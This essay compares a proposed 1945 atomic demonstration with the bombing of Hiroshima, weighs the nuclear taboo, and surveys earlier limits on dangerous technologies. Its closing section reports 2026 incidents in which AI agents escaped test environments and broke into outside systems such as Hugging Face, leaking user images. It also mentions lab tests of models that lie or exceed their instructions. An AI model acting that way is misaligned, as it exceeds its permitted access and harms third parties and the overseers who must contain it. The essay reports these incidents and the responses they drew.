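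Much of the evidence on both sides suggests that the deaths mattered little to Japan's leaders. Asada and Frank rely on the emperor's remark to his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, on 8 August that "such a new weapon" made it less and less possible to continue the war. He was talking about the weapon rather than the people it had killed. His adviser Koichi Kido did recall him saying on 7 August that the war must end to prevent "another tragedy like this", but Hasegawa distrusts Kido, who worked hard to create the legend of a benevolent emperor. American firebombs had killed more than 10,000 Japanese in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima, while the emperor was worrying about the safety of his dynasty's sacred treasures. Hasegawa concludes that the leaders would have sacrificed millions more lives to preserve the imperial system. The destruction alarmed them mostly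 because it might set off a popular revolt.

If so, a demonstration might have told Japan's leaders nearly as much as Hiroshima did. But Hiroshima alone did not make them surrender. On 7 August Togo cabled his ambassador in Moscow, still hoping that the Soviet Union would mediate a peace. The Council did not meet until the morning of 9 August, a few hours after Soviet troops had entered Manchuria. The army minister, Korechika Anami, suggested during the crisis that the Americans might have more than 100 atomic bombs and would strike Tokyo next, but no one changed position. A demonstration would have been a threat of much the same kind.

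The Soviet attack ended the hope of mediation and endangered the dynasty. On 13 August the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, warned that further delay would let the Soviet Union take Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said.

The record does not settle whether the bomb or the Soviet attack led Japan to surrender. In his broadcast of 15 August, the emperor spoke of a "new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union. In his message to soldiers and sailors two days later, he cited the Soviet attack but not the bomb. In an interview with Hibiki Yamaguchi and others, *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2023), Hasegawa says that there is "no smoking gun", partly because the Japanese government burned many of its papers.

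Historians agree somewhat more about what would have happened without atomic attacks. Barton Bernstein has shown that the US Strategic Bombing Survey's own evidence does not support its claim that Japan would have surrendered before November without the bombs or the Soviet attack. But he thinks it "far more likely than not" that the Soviet attack, together with the blockade and conventional air raids, would have brought a surrender by then without the bombs. Hasegawa agrees, and also thinks that the two bombs would probably not have been enough without the Soviet attack. Asada and Frank would disagree with him on this last point.

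A demonstration was therefore unlikely to end the war by itself. Yoshida and von Hippel are a little more hopeful, answering "Possibly" to the question of whether a blast over a forest near Tokyo could have done as much to end the war as the destruction of two distant cities. A demonstration followed by a Soviet attack had a much better chance.

### Four ways it could have gone

| What happens after the United States decides on a demonstration | What would have to be true | What other governments might conclude |
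|---|---|---|
| Japan surrenders because of it | A burned forest or a distant explosion persuades an army that Hiroshima did not | The bomb can win a war without killing anyone |
| Japan fights on and the United States bombs a city | American leaders will not wait for the Soviet attack to take effect | An atomic attack is acceptable after fair warning, or the warning was blackmail |
| The bomb fails to explode | A technical fault in front of witnesses | The weapon is unreliable |
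| The war ends for other reasons, with no atomic attack | The United States holds back its next bombs for some days or weeks | A country at war had the bomb and chose not to use it on people |

A surrender caused by the demonstration would have saved the most lives in 1945, but it might have taught governments that showing the bomb could make an enemy give in. Schelling remarks that since 1945 states have used nuclear weapons successfully for influence, not on the battlefield. A bloodless victory over Japan would have been the most impressive example of such influence, and every ambitious government would have wanted the same power. Some leader might eventually have threatened an enemy who refused to yield, and then had to choose between backing down and carrying out the threat.

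Bombing a city after the demonstration would have been hard to defend. Wellerstein asks how the United States could have announced such a weapon, declined to kill anyone with it, and then threatened to use it on civilians without this looking like "pure blackmail, pure terrorism". Franck's committee wanted the Allies and the American public to approve any attack first, which partly answers this objection. But their approval could have done more lasting harm than a unilateral American attack, because it would have created a procedure for using the bomb legitimately.

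The attack also might not have stopped at two cities. Hasegawa counts seven bombs due by 1 November, and wonders whether America would have been willing to use them all and whether so many attacks would have weakened or hardened Japanese resistance. The next target did not have to be a city. In 1943 American planners discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese naval base at Truk in the Pacific. Truk no longer mattered by 1945, but Wellerstein points out in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* (2015) that other targets remained where an attack would have killed fewer civilians.

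In Latham's second story, in Genealogies of Modernity's *Nuclear Counterfactuals* (2021), the Americans try to do without the bomb but use it anyway. They invade the southern island of Kyushu three months early, expecting about 350,000 defenders, and meet 917,000. They resort to poison gas, then drop atomic bombs on the Japanese garrison on 20 August, and finally bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki as well. The story is a poor forecast, since the real invasion was planned for 1 November and Latham's emperor holds out even after Soviet troops land on Hokkaido. But it raises a possibility that defenders of a demonstration tend to overlook, that the first victims might have been soldiers. Bombing soldiers would have set a precedent for using atomic weapons on the battlefield, and no such precedent exists yet.

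A failed demonstration would probably have led to an attack on a city too. Wellerstein says in a reply to readers on his blog that the engineers expected the uranium bomb to go off even if its parts came together imperfectly. The plutonium bomb had charges in its nose that would have blown it apart if the firing mechanism failed. Witnesses on the island might then have found no crater, only plutonium scattered over the ground. The United States could have tried again within weeks, but officials who had warned against a demonstration would have had a strong case for dropping the next bomb on a real target.

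The Franck Report's plan would have had a fair test only if the war had ended without an atomic attack, and the evidence on Japan's surrender makes this a realistic possibility. Stalin had told Truman that he would attack Japan around 15 August, and Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." After Hiroshima, once Stalin learned that Japan had not surrendered and was still asking him to mediate, he brought the attack forward by two days. A demonstration in early August would have given him the same reason to hurry. If Japan had then taken as long to surrender as it did, the United States would have had to hold back its second bomb for a week or so. That would have been politically difficult while Americans were still dying, but a government that had just boasted of its restraint would have had some reason to wait.

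A later Japanese surrender would have helped the Soviet Union. Hasegawa thinks that if Japan had not surrendered in August, Soviet forces could have taken Manchuria, southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands by early September, and possibly all of Korea. The United States might even have agreed to divide Hokkaido. Latham goes further and imagines a North Japan that invades South Japan in 1950. Sparing the cities could therefore have changed where the next war took place and the circumstances in which the bomb might first have been used.

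### The case that it would have set a precedent

Suppose the war had ended this way, and the United States could tell the world that it had held the bomb and not used it, even in the fourth year of a total war against an enemy that had attacked it first. A later president who wanted to use the bomb in a smaller war would have had to explain why his reasons were better than Truman's. The real history gives such a president an easier comparison, because he can say that the United States has used the bomb before and that it ended a war. *Nuclear Weapons Didn't Save Lives in 1945. They Wouldn't Today Either*, a 2026 article by the campaign group World BEYOND War, reports that some people have defended a nuclear attack on Iran as the right and moral choice by comparing it to the bombings of 1945.

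A demonstration would also have marked the bomb as special from the start. Wellerstein says that by holding one, American leaders would have implied that this was "perhaps not just another weapon", and that people would then have seen any attack as crossing a line. In fact, that line took more than a decade to form, and Dulles spent several years trying to erase it. A reader of Wellerstein's blog considered gas, bomber aircraft, rockets and jets, and could think of no earlier weapon that a government had demonstrated before using it in war. Introducing the bomb in a new way would itself have set it apart. If Schelling is right that non-use is a convention that relies on a clear line, sparing the cities would also have helped because "never" is a clearer line than "never since Nagasaki".

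One reason to doubt that this precedent would have held is that leaders can believe a weapon is uniquely dangerous and use it anyway. Truman recalled that Stimson was unsure whether to use the bomb because it might end up destroying the whole world. Truman said that he "felt the same fear", in a passage that Kuznick quotes, but both men went ahead.

Restraint also requires little sacrifice when a war is nearly won. By August 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and could not supply its factories, so declining to use the bomb would have prolonged the war by some weeks at most. In the summer of 1950, American troops were trapped around Pusan and faced defeat. A general who wanted to use the bomb there could reasonably have argued that Truman needed it in Korea even though he had not needed it against Japan.

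The precedent would also have had to survive the failure of international control. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American leaders would have faced heavy pressure to withdraw the renunciation and rely on a growing arsenal. The memory of sparing the cities would have had some influence on public debate, but opponents could have called the decision a mistake that the Soviet Union had exploited.

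### The case that it would only have postponed the first use

People who doubt that sparing the cities would have set a precedent usually argue that some government would have used the bomb sooner or later, because nobody would have understood it until it had destroyed a city. That first use would have come when bombs were more numerous and more powerful, and when the enemy could retaliate. Wellerstein finds himself "somewhat agreeing" with scientists who thought it better to "draw blood" with the small, crude bombs of 1945 before much larger ones arrived.

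The Korean War is the obvious test of whether sparing the cities would only have postponed the first use. Robert Farley, writing on Lawyers, Guns & Money, calls the possible use of atomic weapons there in 1950 and 1951 one of the great unanswered questions of the early Cold War. We can estimate what sparing Hiroshima would have changed by asking which of Truman's reasons for not using the bomb in Korea depended on the bombing of Hiroshima.

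Most of Truman's reasons for not using the bomb in Korea did not depend on Hiroshima. His commanders had few good targets, his planners wanted to save bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, and his government feared starting that war. American allies objected too. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to beg Truman not to use it, and Schelling recalls that the House of Commons thought Britain deserved a say because it had helped to build the weapon. Attlee knew about Hiroshima, but he also had reason to fear that a wider war would reach Britain, and he would have feared that even if no city had been bombed with an atomic weapon.

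Truman's revulsion at killing women and children with the bomb owed much to Hiroshima. So did the State Department's warning that Asians would be outraged if the next atomic bomb also fell on an Asian population. A column in the NZ Herald notes that Truman never explained why he did not use the bomb in Korea, and offers this revulsion as one possible reason and the Soviet bomb as another. Schelling does not recall anyone in Washington worrying much about spoiling a tradition of non-use, so concern for that tradition was not yet a restraint.

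Without Hiroshima, Truman would have lost only some of his reasons to hold back, and a demonstration would have given him a new one, since using the bomb would have broken his own public promise. He would probably have been more likely to use it in Korea than he was, but it is hard to argue that the chance would have been above one half. If Soviet troops had occupied all of Korea in 1945, there would have been no South Korea for the North to invade, and the first test of the precedent would have come somewhere else.

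Schelling sees two possible outcomes if Truman had used the bomb in Korea. The horror of Hiroshima might have been repeated, and the curse on nuclear weapons might have grown even heavier. Or the bomb might have proved useful, shortening the war and perhaps even reducing casualties on both sides. He thinks much might have depended on how carefully the Americans kept to military targets. He was imagining a second use after Hiroshima, but the same two outcomes are possible for a first use, and it then seems more likely that the bomb would have proved useful. Bombs dropped on troops in the mountains would have killed soldiers, far from most cameras. People who had never seen a picture of a city burned by an atomic bomb could easily have concluded that the bomb was just very large artillery. They would then have learned the opposite of what Compton and Teller hoped, and the next president would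 have found it easier to order another use. *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken* (Quester, 2005) observes that the prospect of another nuclear attack is so horrible that few people are ready to consider what would happen next.

Some American officials would have welcomed a small, clean first use because it could have made later use more acceptable. In 1954 Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, considered using atomic bombs to rescue French troops besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to Schelling, who follows the historian McGeorge Bundy, they were interested both in the battle and in the chance of "making the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable". Without the example of Hiroshima, they might have met less resistance.

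The postponement argument is often vague about when the later attack would have happened, but the date affects how bad it would have been. A first use in Korea in 1950 would still have involved bombs not vastly more powerful than those of 1945, against an enemy whose Soviet ally had very few. The worst outcomes would have required hydrogen bombs and large arsenals on both sides, as in the Cuban crisis of 1962. But the later the first use, the more time people would have had to learn about the bomb in other ways. By 1962 they would have seen the hydrogen bomb tests, the sick fishermen of the *Lucky Dragon* and radioactive fallout in milk, and both superpowers would have had good reason to fear retaliation. Someone who argues that Hiroshima prevented a nuclear war in 1962 must explain why none of this would have been enough to prevent it. The argument is more plausible for the years between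 1945 and 1954, when people had hardly any other way to learn the same lesson, but a nuclear war in those years would probably have been smaller.

### What historians have concluded

Few historians take a side. Wellerstein says he does not know who was right. He asks what people would point to, without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to explain why nobody should use nuclear weapons. He writes that the Holocaust led the world mostly to renounce genocide, and that "maybe it took Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the nuclear taboo to be established", though he immediately adds "arguably". But mass killing has happened again since 1945, in Cambodia and Rwanda among other places, so an appalling example does not reliably stop people from repeating it.

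Yoshida and von Hippel lean the same way, but they guess only that the taboo would have been weaker, and a weaker taboo might still have been enough. Harding (2025), a historian of Japan and India, writes that until now it has been possible to argue that Hiroshima served as the clearest possible warning. But he thinks people 80 years from now may decide that we "simply got lucky for a while". Tannenwald also thinks it was "by no means inevitable" that a tradition of non-use would follow the bombings.

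Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who welcomed Hiroshima's almost religious status, was less hesitant. He also believed that using the bomb had saved both American and Japanese lives. He considered Hiroshima fortunate, but pointedly did not say the same of Nagasaki.

Hasegawa rejects attempts to justify the bombing. He does not say what would have happened if the United States had spared the cities, so he does not directly contradict Wellerstein's guess. He says that, as an American citizen, he wants his country to recognize the bombing as a war crime so that it will not repeat the mistake. On this view, Hiroshima can serve as a warning only to the extent that people condemn it, because someone who believes that the bombing was necessary and saved lives has learned that a nuclear attack on a city can be the right decision. Hasegawa also doubts that the taboo will last, and thinks that only abolishing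 nuclear weapons would rule out another use.

His view helps to explain a weakness in the postponement argument, whose proponents tend to assume that everyone learned the same lesson from the bombings. Dulles, Truman and the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's surveys all knew about Hiroshima but drew very different conclusions from it.

### How much restraint would offset the deaths

According to the postponement argument, the bombings killed people in 1945 but saved more lives later. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows what would have to be true for that to be right. It leaves aside whether the bombings shortened the war with Japan.

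Suppose the bombings killed 200,000 people, which is within Latham's range of 129,000 to 226,000. Suppose also that a later nuclear war would have killed *W* people, and that the bombings lowered the probability of that war by *r*. The expected number of lives saved is then *r* × *W*. For the bombings to have saved at least as many lives as they took, *r* must be at least 200,000 divided by *W*.

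| Deaths in the later war | Necessary fall in its probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10 percentage points | From 30 to 20 percent |
| 20 million | 1 percentage point | From 30 to 29 percent |
| 200 million | 0.1 percentage points | From 30 to 29.9 percent |

If the later war had been a limited one in Korea that killed 200,000 people, the bombings would have saved as many lives as they took only if they had cut the probability of that war from 100% to zero. If it had killed 200 million, cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would have been enough. These figures make it seem easy to believe that Hiroshima saved lives on balance. Many people who find the bombings terrible but useful probably have a similar calculation in mind.

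The first reason the sum does not justify the bombings is that it compares them with a world that had seen nothing of the bomb, when it should compare them with a demonstration. If the chance of a later war were, say, 10 percent with the bomb unseen, 4 percent after a demonstration, and 3 percent after Hiroshima, the bombings would have lowered the risk by seven percentage points compared with the first case but by only one compared with a demonstration. Only the restraint that a demonstration would have failed to produce counts in favor of the bombings, and nobody knows how much that was.

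We do not know that the bombings reduced the risk of a later war at all. They may have raised it by giving governments an example of a nuclear attack that seemed to work, or by making it harder for the Soviet Union to trust American offers. If lowering the risk by one in a thousand is enough to excuse 200,000 deaths, then raising it by the same amount would double the deaths counted against the bombings. Historians cannot measure the chance of a war that never happened to within ten percentage points, let alone a tenth of one, so anyone who assumes a large enough war can make the calculation come out either way.

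To offset the roughly 74,000 deaths at Nagasaki, the second bombing would have had to lower the risk of a war that killed 20 million by 0.37 percentage points beyond any reduction Hiroshima had already achieved. It is difficult to see how it could have done so. People who were not horrified by one destroyed city were unlikely to change their minds after two, and the psychic numbing found in surveys suggests that the second would have added little feeling.

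American leaders also did not base their decision on any such calculation. Compton and Teller hoped that an attack would frighten the world into peace, but they gave no estimate of how likely this was. A good result that came about in another way, partly by luck, cannot show that the decision was reasonable when the leaders made it.

Even if the calculation were reliable, the moral objection would remain. The people of Hiroshima had not agreed to die as a warning to others, and most of them were civilians whom the laws and customs of war were supposed to protect. Anyone who accepts the calculation as a justification must also accept it in the future. If deaths in a city produce restraint, and that restraint weakens as the survivors die and memories fade, then at some point the same calculation would justify destroying another city to renew it.

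## Dangerous technologies that were limited before they caused mass harm

Governments and scientists have limited several dangerous technologies before they caused mass harm, or before the public knew of any. These cases are evidence against the claim that nations limit a dangerous technology only after it has killed many people. If that claim were always true, a demonstration could hardly have worked. The claim often underlies the view that only another destroyed city could renew the world's restraint, which assumes that no milder warning would work. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a review of attempts to limit weapons since ancient times, gives the claim some support. It says that governments did not fully realize the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them.

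### Poison gas before and after its victims

Governments first tried to ban poison gas before its mass use, though people usually cite it as a weapon banned only afterward. At the Hague Conference of 1899 they agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove such shells inhumane, since nobody had developed them. The ban did not cover canisters, a gap Germany exploited early in the First World War, and gas went on to kill roughly 90,000 soldiers.

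The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas, but countries could still make and store it. Several major powers, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation did more than the law to enforce the ban. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with gas, and Bashar al-Assad later gassed Syrians who could not retaliate in kind. The memory of the soldiers who died in the trenches did not prevent these attacks. Governments banned production and possession only in 1993, in a convention that the Hoover Institution says made the rule much stronger, partly because it provided for inspections.

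The history of poison gas therefore supports the weaker claim that mass death helped turn a narrow rule into a widely recognized one. The rule still depended on fear of retaliation and, much later, on inspectors.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers as weapons against people. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a Red Cross lawyer who followed the negotiations, explains that a few interested governments opposed the proposal and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Doctors and laser specialists worked out what a beam would do to the eye. They also compared sudden blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better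 to blind a soldier than to kill him.

Lasers had already injured a few people. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) mentions an American crew member who suffered a "visual injury" in one of four incidents involving Soviet ships in 1989, and at least two American service members with laser injuries from the Gulf War. But lasers had not injured people in large numbers, so the Red Cross put soldiers blinded by gas on the cover of its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The brochure called for a ban before the world saw "a flood of blinded soldiers or civilians".

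Most governments remained indifferent to blinding laser weapons until they were nearly on the market. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy one that fitted on a rifle and could permanently blind people up to a kilometer away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant. Neil Renic, writing about autonomous weapons, similarly argues that the best time to secure controls is when a battle-ready version seems imminent.

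In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a ban on blinding lasers outright. Human Rights Watch then published details of ten American laser programs, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. On 31 August the military signed a $16.8 million contract for rifle-mounted lasers, but the next day the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently. It canceled the program on 5 October. By then, according to Peters, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one.

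On 13 October, a conference in Vienna adopted a ban on using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban does not prohibit making or storing them, and it allows blindness as a side effect of other military lasers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it has no provisions for inspection. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 member states as of July 2024.

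The ban has still held well. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict. Crootof attributes this largely to how little armies gave up. Lasers that dazzle temporarily can often do the same job, and armies may still use lasers to aim and even to kill. She was warning against using the protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has since cited it as a precedent for its own proposal.

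The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without mass casualties from lasers, but it relied on the memory of men blinded by gas. After a demonstration, opponents of the atomic bomb could likewise have cited the gas casualties, as Franck's committee in effect already had. They could also have cited the factory workers who died in the 1920s after painting watch dials with radium, but neither group's injuries would have shown what an atomic bomb does to a city.

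### A hole over an empty continent

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information about CFCs, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The agreement contained no controls, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

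Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. In August 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon led a team there. Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth* says the team found the first direct evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Formal talks on limits began that December, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later. An American negotiator says in an oral history from ADST, a diplomatic history association, that the first talks covered only eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons used mainly to fight fires.

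Of these warnings, the ozone hole was the most like the demonstration Franck proposed. Solomon remembers it as "far, far worse than our worst nightmare", yet it opened over a continent with almost no inhabitants and killed nobody immediately. Any country with the right instruments could check it.

The ozone hole was only one reason governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Dialogue Earth argues that they could act because industry had substitutes and expected to profit from them, which made scientific certainty less important. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) shows that the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped win over a divided cabinet. The economists had concluded that preventing future deaths from skin cancer was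 worth far more than the controls would cost. The low cost of prevention was part of the reason predicted deaths were persuasive in this case.

Governments later tightened the limits, and most CFC production had ended by 2010. When emissions of one banned CFC rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions soon fell. The ozone layer is recovering slowly.

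### Biologists who paused their own work

The scientists who paused genetic research in 1974 had much less evidence, since nobody had fallen ill and nobody knew how likely an accident was. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how experiments by two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford set off both fear and excitement. Some researchers worried that bacteria with new genes might become new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). Berg later recalled a fear of accidentally producing agents that caused cancer, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*.

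In July 1974 a committee under Berg publicly asked colleagues to suspend a large category of experiments. According to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, such a pause in basic research was unprecedented, and it worked. About 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume with precautions suited to the estimated danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next several years as the feared accidents did not happen.

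The biologists who saw the danger also ran the laboratories, so they could stop the experiments themselves, while Franck and his colleagues could only write to the officials who controlled the bomb. Katja Grace notes in a case study of the meeting that the group that designed the guidelines was mostly scientists. The pause also required little sacrifice, since it delayed a young field by some months.

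The Asilomar conference was limited in scope, though one speaker quoted by Michigan Public says it has become a "mythical sort of event". Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) is by a lay participant who brought many of the conference's leaders back 25 years later. They agreed that it had succeeded only because the organizers confined it to questions of safety. The organizers had left out the use of the new technique in weapons, which Soviet scientists were already beginning to explore.

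### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

Biological weapons had killed people long before any country renounced them. Japanese forces spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. But the American authorities protected the scientists responsible in return for their data, and for decades few people outside China heard about the victims. Public horror at these deaths therefore cannot explain much of the US decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969.

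By the late 1960s, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). President Nixon renounced the American ones on 25 November 1969. The program had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, a step that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to the biologist Matthew Meselson. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile within about three years.

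The decision to give up biological weapons had international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary of Tucker and Mahan's study. The government said the weapons were unpredictable, and it had also concluded that they were of limited use on the battlefield. It had nuclear weapons to deter an enemy who might use germs first, so the atomic bomb was one of the things that made biological weapons easy to give up.

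The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Governments did not accept the same limits on gas until 1993, although gas had far more known victims. If restraint depended only on the number of known dead, the ban on possessing gas should have come first. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon's announcement was supposed to help bring about treaties, but the Senate ratified neither the convention nor the earlier Geneva Protocol in his first term.

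The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and continued the program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Officials from the program later said they had never believed the Americans had really ended their own, much as the Soviet observers at Bikini had not believed the American promise to destroy the bombs.

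The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The laser protocol has no inspectors either, but countries have complied with it, probably because no army wanted the weapon very much. Governments did want atomic bombs, so the Soviet breach is a better guide to how well an atomic agreement without inspection would have worked. It supports the Franck Report's warning against relying on paper agreements.

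### What the early limits had in common

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether arms control succeeds or fails depends on its feasibility and desirability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether others can see violations, and how many countries have to agree. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value, which they consider the most important factor, against its perceived horribleness. Secure World Foundation's *Evolution of Treaties from Conception to Birth* likewise lists weapons of "relative military obsolescence" among the areas where arms treaties have succeeded, along with "reactive instruments".

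The table compares the four early cases with the atomic bomb.

| Technology | Whose consent mattered most | Substitute | Military value | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | A few countries developing them | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | Modest | Medical studies; weapons advertised for sale |
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of biologists | Safer experiments | Not the issue | A plausible accident that nobody could measure |
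| CFCs | A few large producers and their governments | Replacements in development | None to speak of | A measured loss of ozone |
| Biological weapons | The two superpowers | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Doubtful | Secret tests and unpredictable effects |
| The atomic bomb in 1945 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Firebombing against Japan; nothing comparable later | Very high | The New Mexico test |

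These cases are mostly successes, so they cannot show how often early efforts fail. The 1899 Hague Conference also adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed extending it. People had foreseen the danger to cities, but the ban lapsed once flight looked useful in war, and bombers later burned Tokyo.

The atomic bomb had some of the advantages of the technologies that were successfully limited. Only one country had it, so an agreement would at first have needed the consent of very few governments. The New Mexico test had provided a measurable warning, and foreign witnesses could have watched another test. The bomb also had a substitute in the war against Japan, though hardly a humane one, since conventional bombers were already destroying Japanese cities.

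The atomic bomb's military value made it much harder to limit. Scharre and Lamberth call nuclear weapons "uniquely effective" and say this is why campaigns for worldwide disarmament have failed. After the war, no other weapon could do as much damage as cheaply.

The bomb's military value would have made a demonstration an ambiguous warning. An atomic explosion on an island would have shown witnesses that the bomb was dangerous, but also that it was a weapon worth having. By contrast, measurements of the ozone hole gave people a reason to stop making CFCs and no reason to make more, because the hole was of no use to any government.

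The money already spent on the bomb was probably a smaller obstacle than timing. The United States canceled its blinding lasers after spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and gave up biological weapons after a quarter century of work. In 1980, David Collingridge argued that while a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it (ICRC 2019). A demonstration in 1945 would have been an attempt to escape this dilemma by revealing the harm while only one country had the weapon. It would have left only a few years to reach an agreement before the first Soviet test.

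These obstacles apply mainly to limits on building the bomb. A rule against using it in war would have been much easier to keep, because the rule is as clear as "no gas" and no country could secretly destroy a city or an army with an atomic bomb. A government that obeyed the rule would also have kept most of the weapon's value, since a bomb can deter an enemy without exploding. An army that gives up using blinding lasers, by contrast, gets nothing from keeping them in storage.

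## What evidence of AI danger short of disaster has changed so far

By December 2026, no artificial intelligence (AI) system had caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but developers and governments had considerable evidence that the most capable systems could be dangerous. Their responses are evidence of whether, as Franck hoped, people will act on a danger they understand before it has killed anyone.

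Some evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers stage a situation to see whether a model will lie, cheat or exceed its instructions. Some comes from real incidents, in which a model has done such things to outsiders, usually with little known harm. Companies also sometimes discover that a model has a dangerous ability and report it before anyone has misused it. These reports come closest to the demonstration the Franck Report proposed. The incidents are more like Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that alarmed the public because it went wrong.

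A response that follows a piece of evidence may have had other causes. More of the response can be attributed to the evidence if the people who acted cited it as their reason, sacrificed something to act, and had held back when they knew less.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The US government asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company's systems |
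| Early August | OpenAI pauses some work on a model called Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House |
| October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
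| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model |
| 2 December | The US government calls for faster replacement of vulnerable encryption |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models found weaknesses in encryption |

### Agents that broke into other organizations

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, build AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, agents at both companies got out of closed test environments and entered other organizations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's model, Claude, attacked three organizations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

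These were the best-known of many cases. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, but OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the most severe the company had seen.

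The total sounds more alarming than it should because it includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small rate of bad behavior produces a large number of incidents. But sources told Mills that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands, and some executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that AI companies could prevent all such behavior.

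On 18 August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also began to rewrite its own safety rules. Its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI would not have accepted this lightly, because it was short of computing power. In September it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan to save capacity for existing ones.

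The breach probably caused much of this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives it as one of two reasons for the new safeguards. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The same leadership therefore did little when it had only warnings, but stopped some of its most valuable work after the breach.

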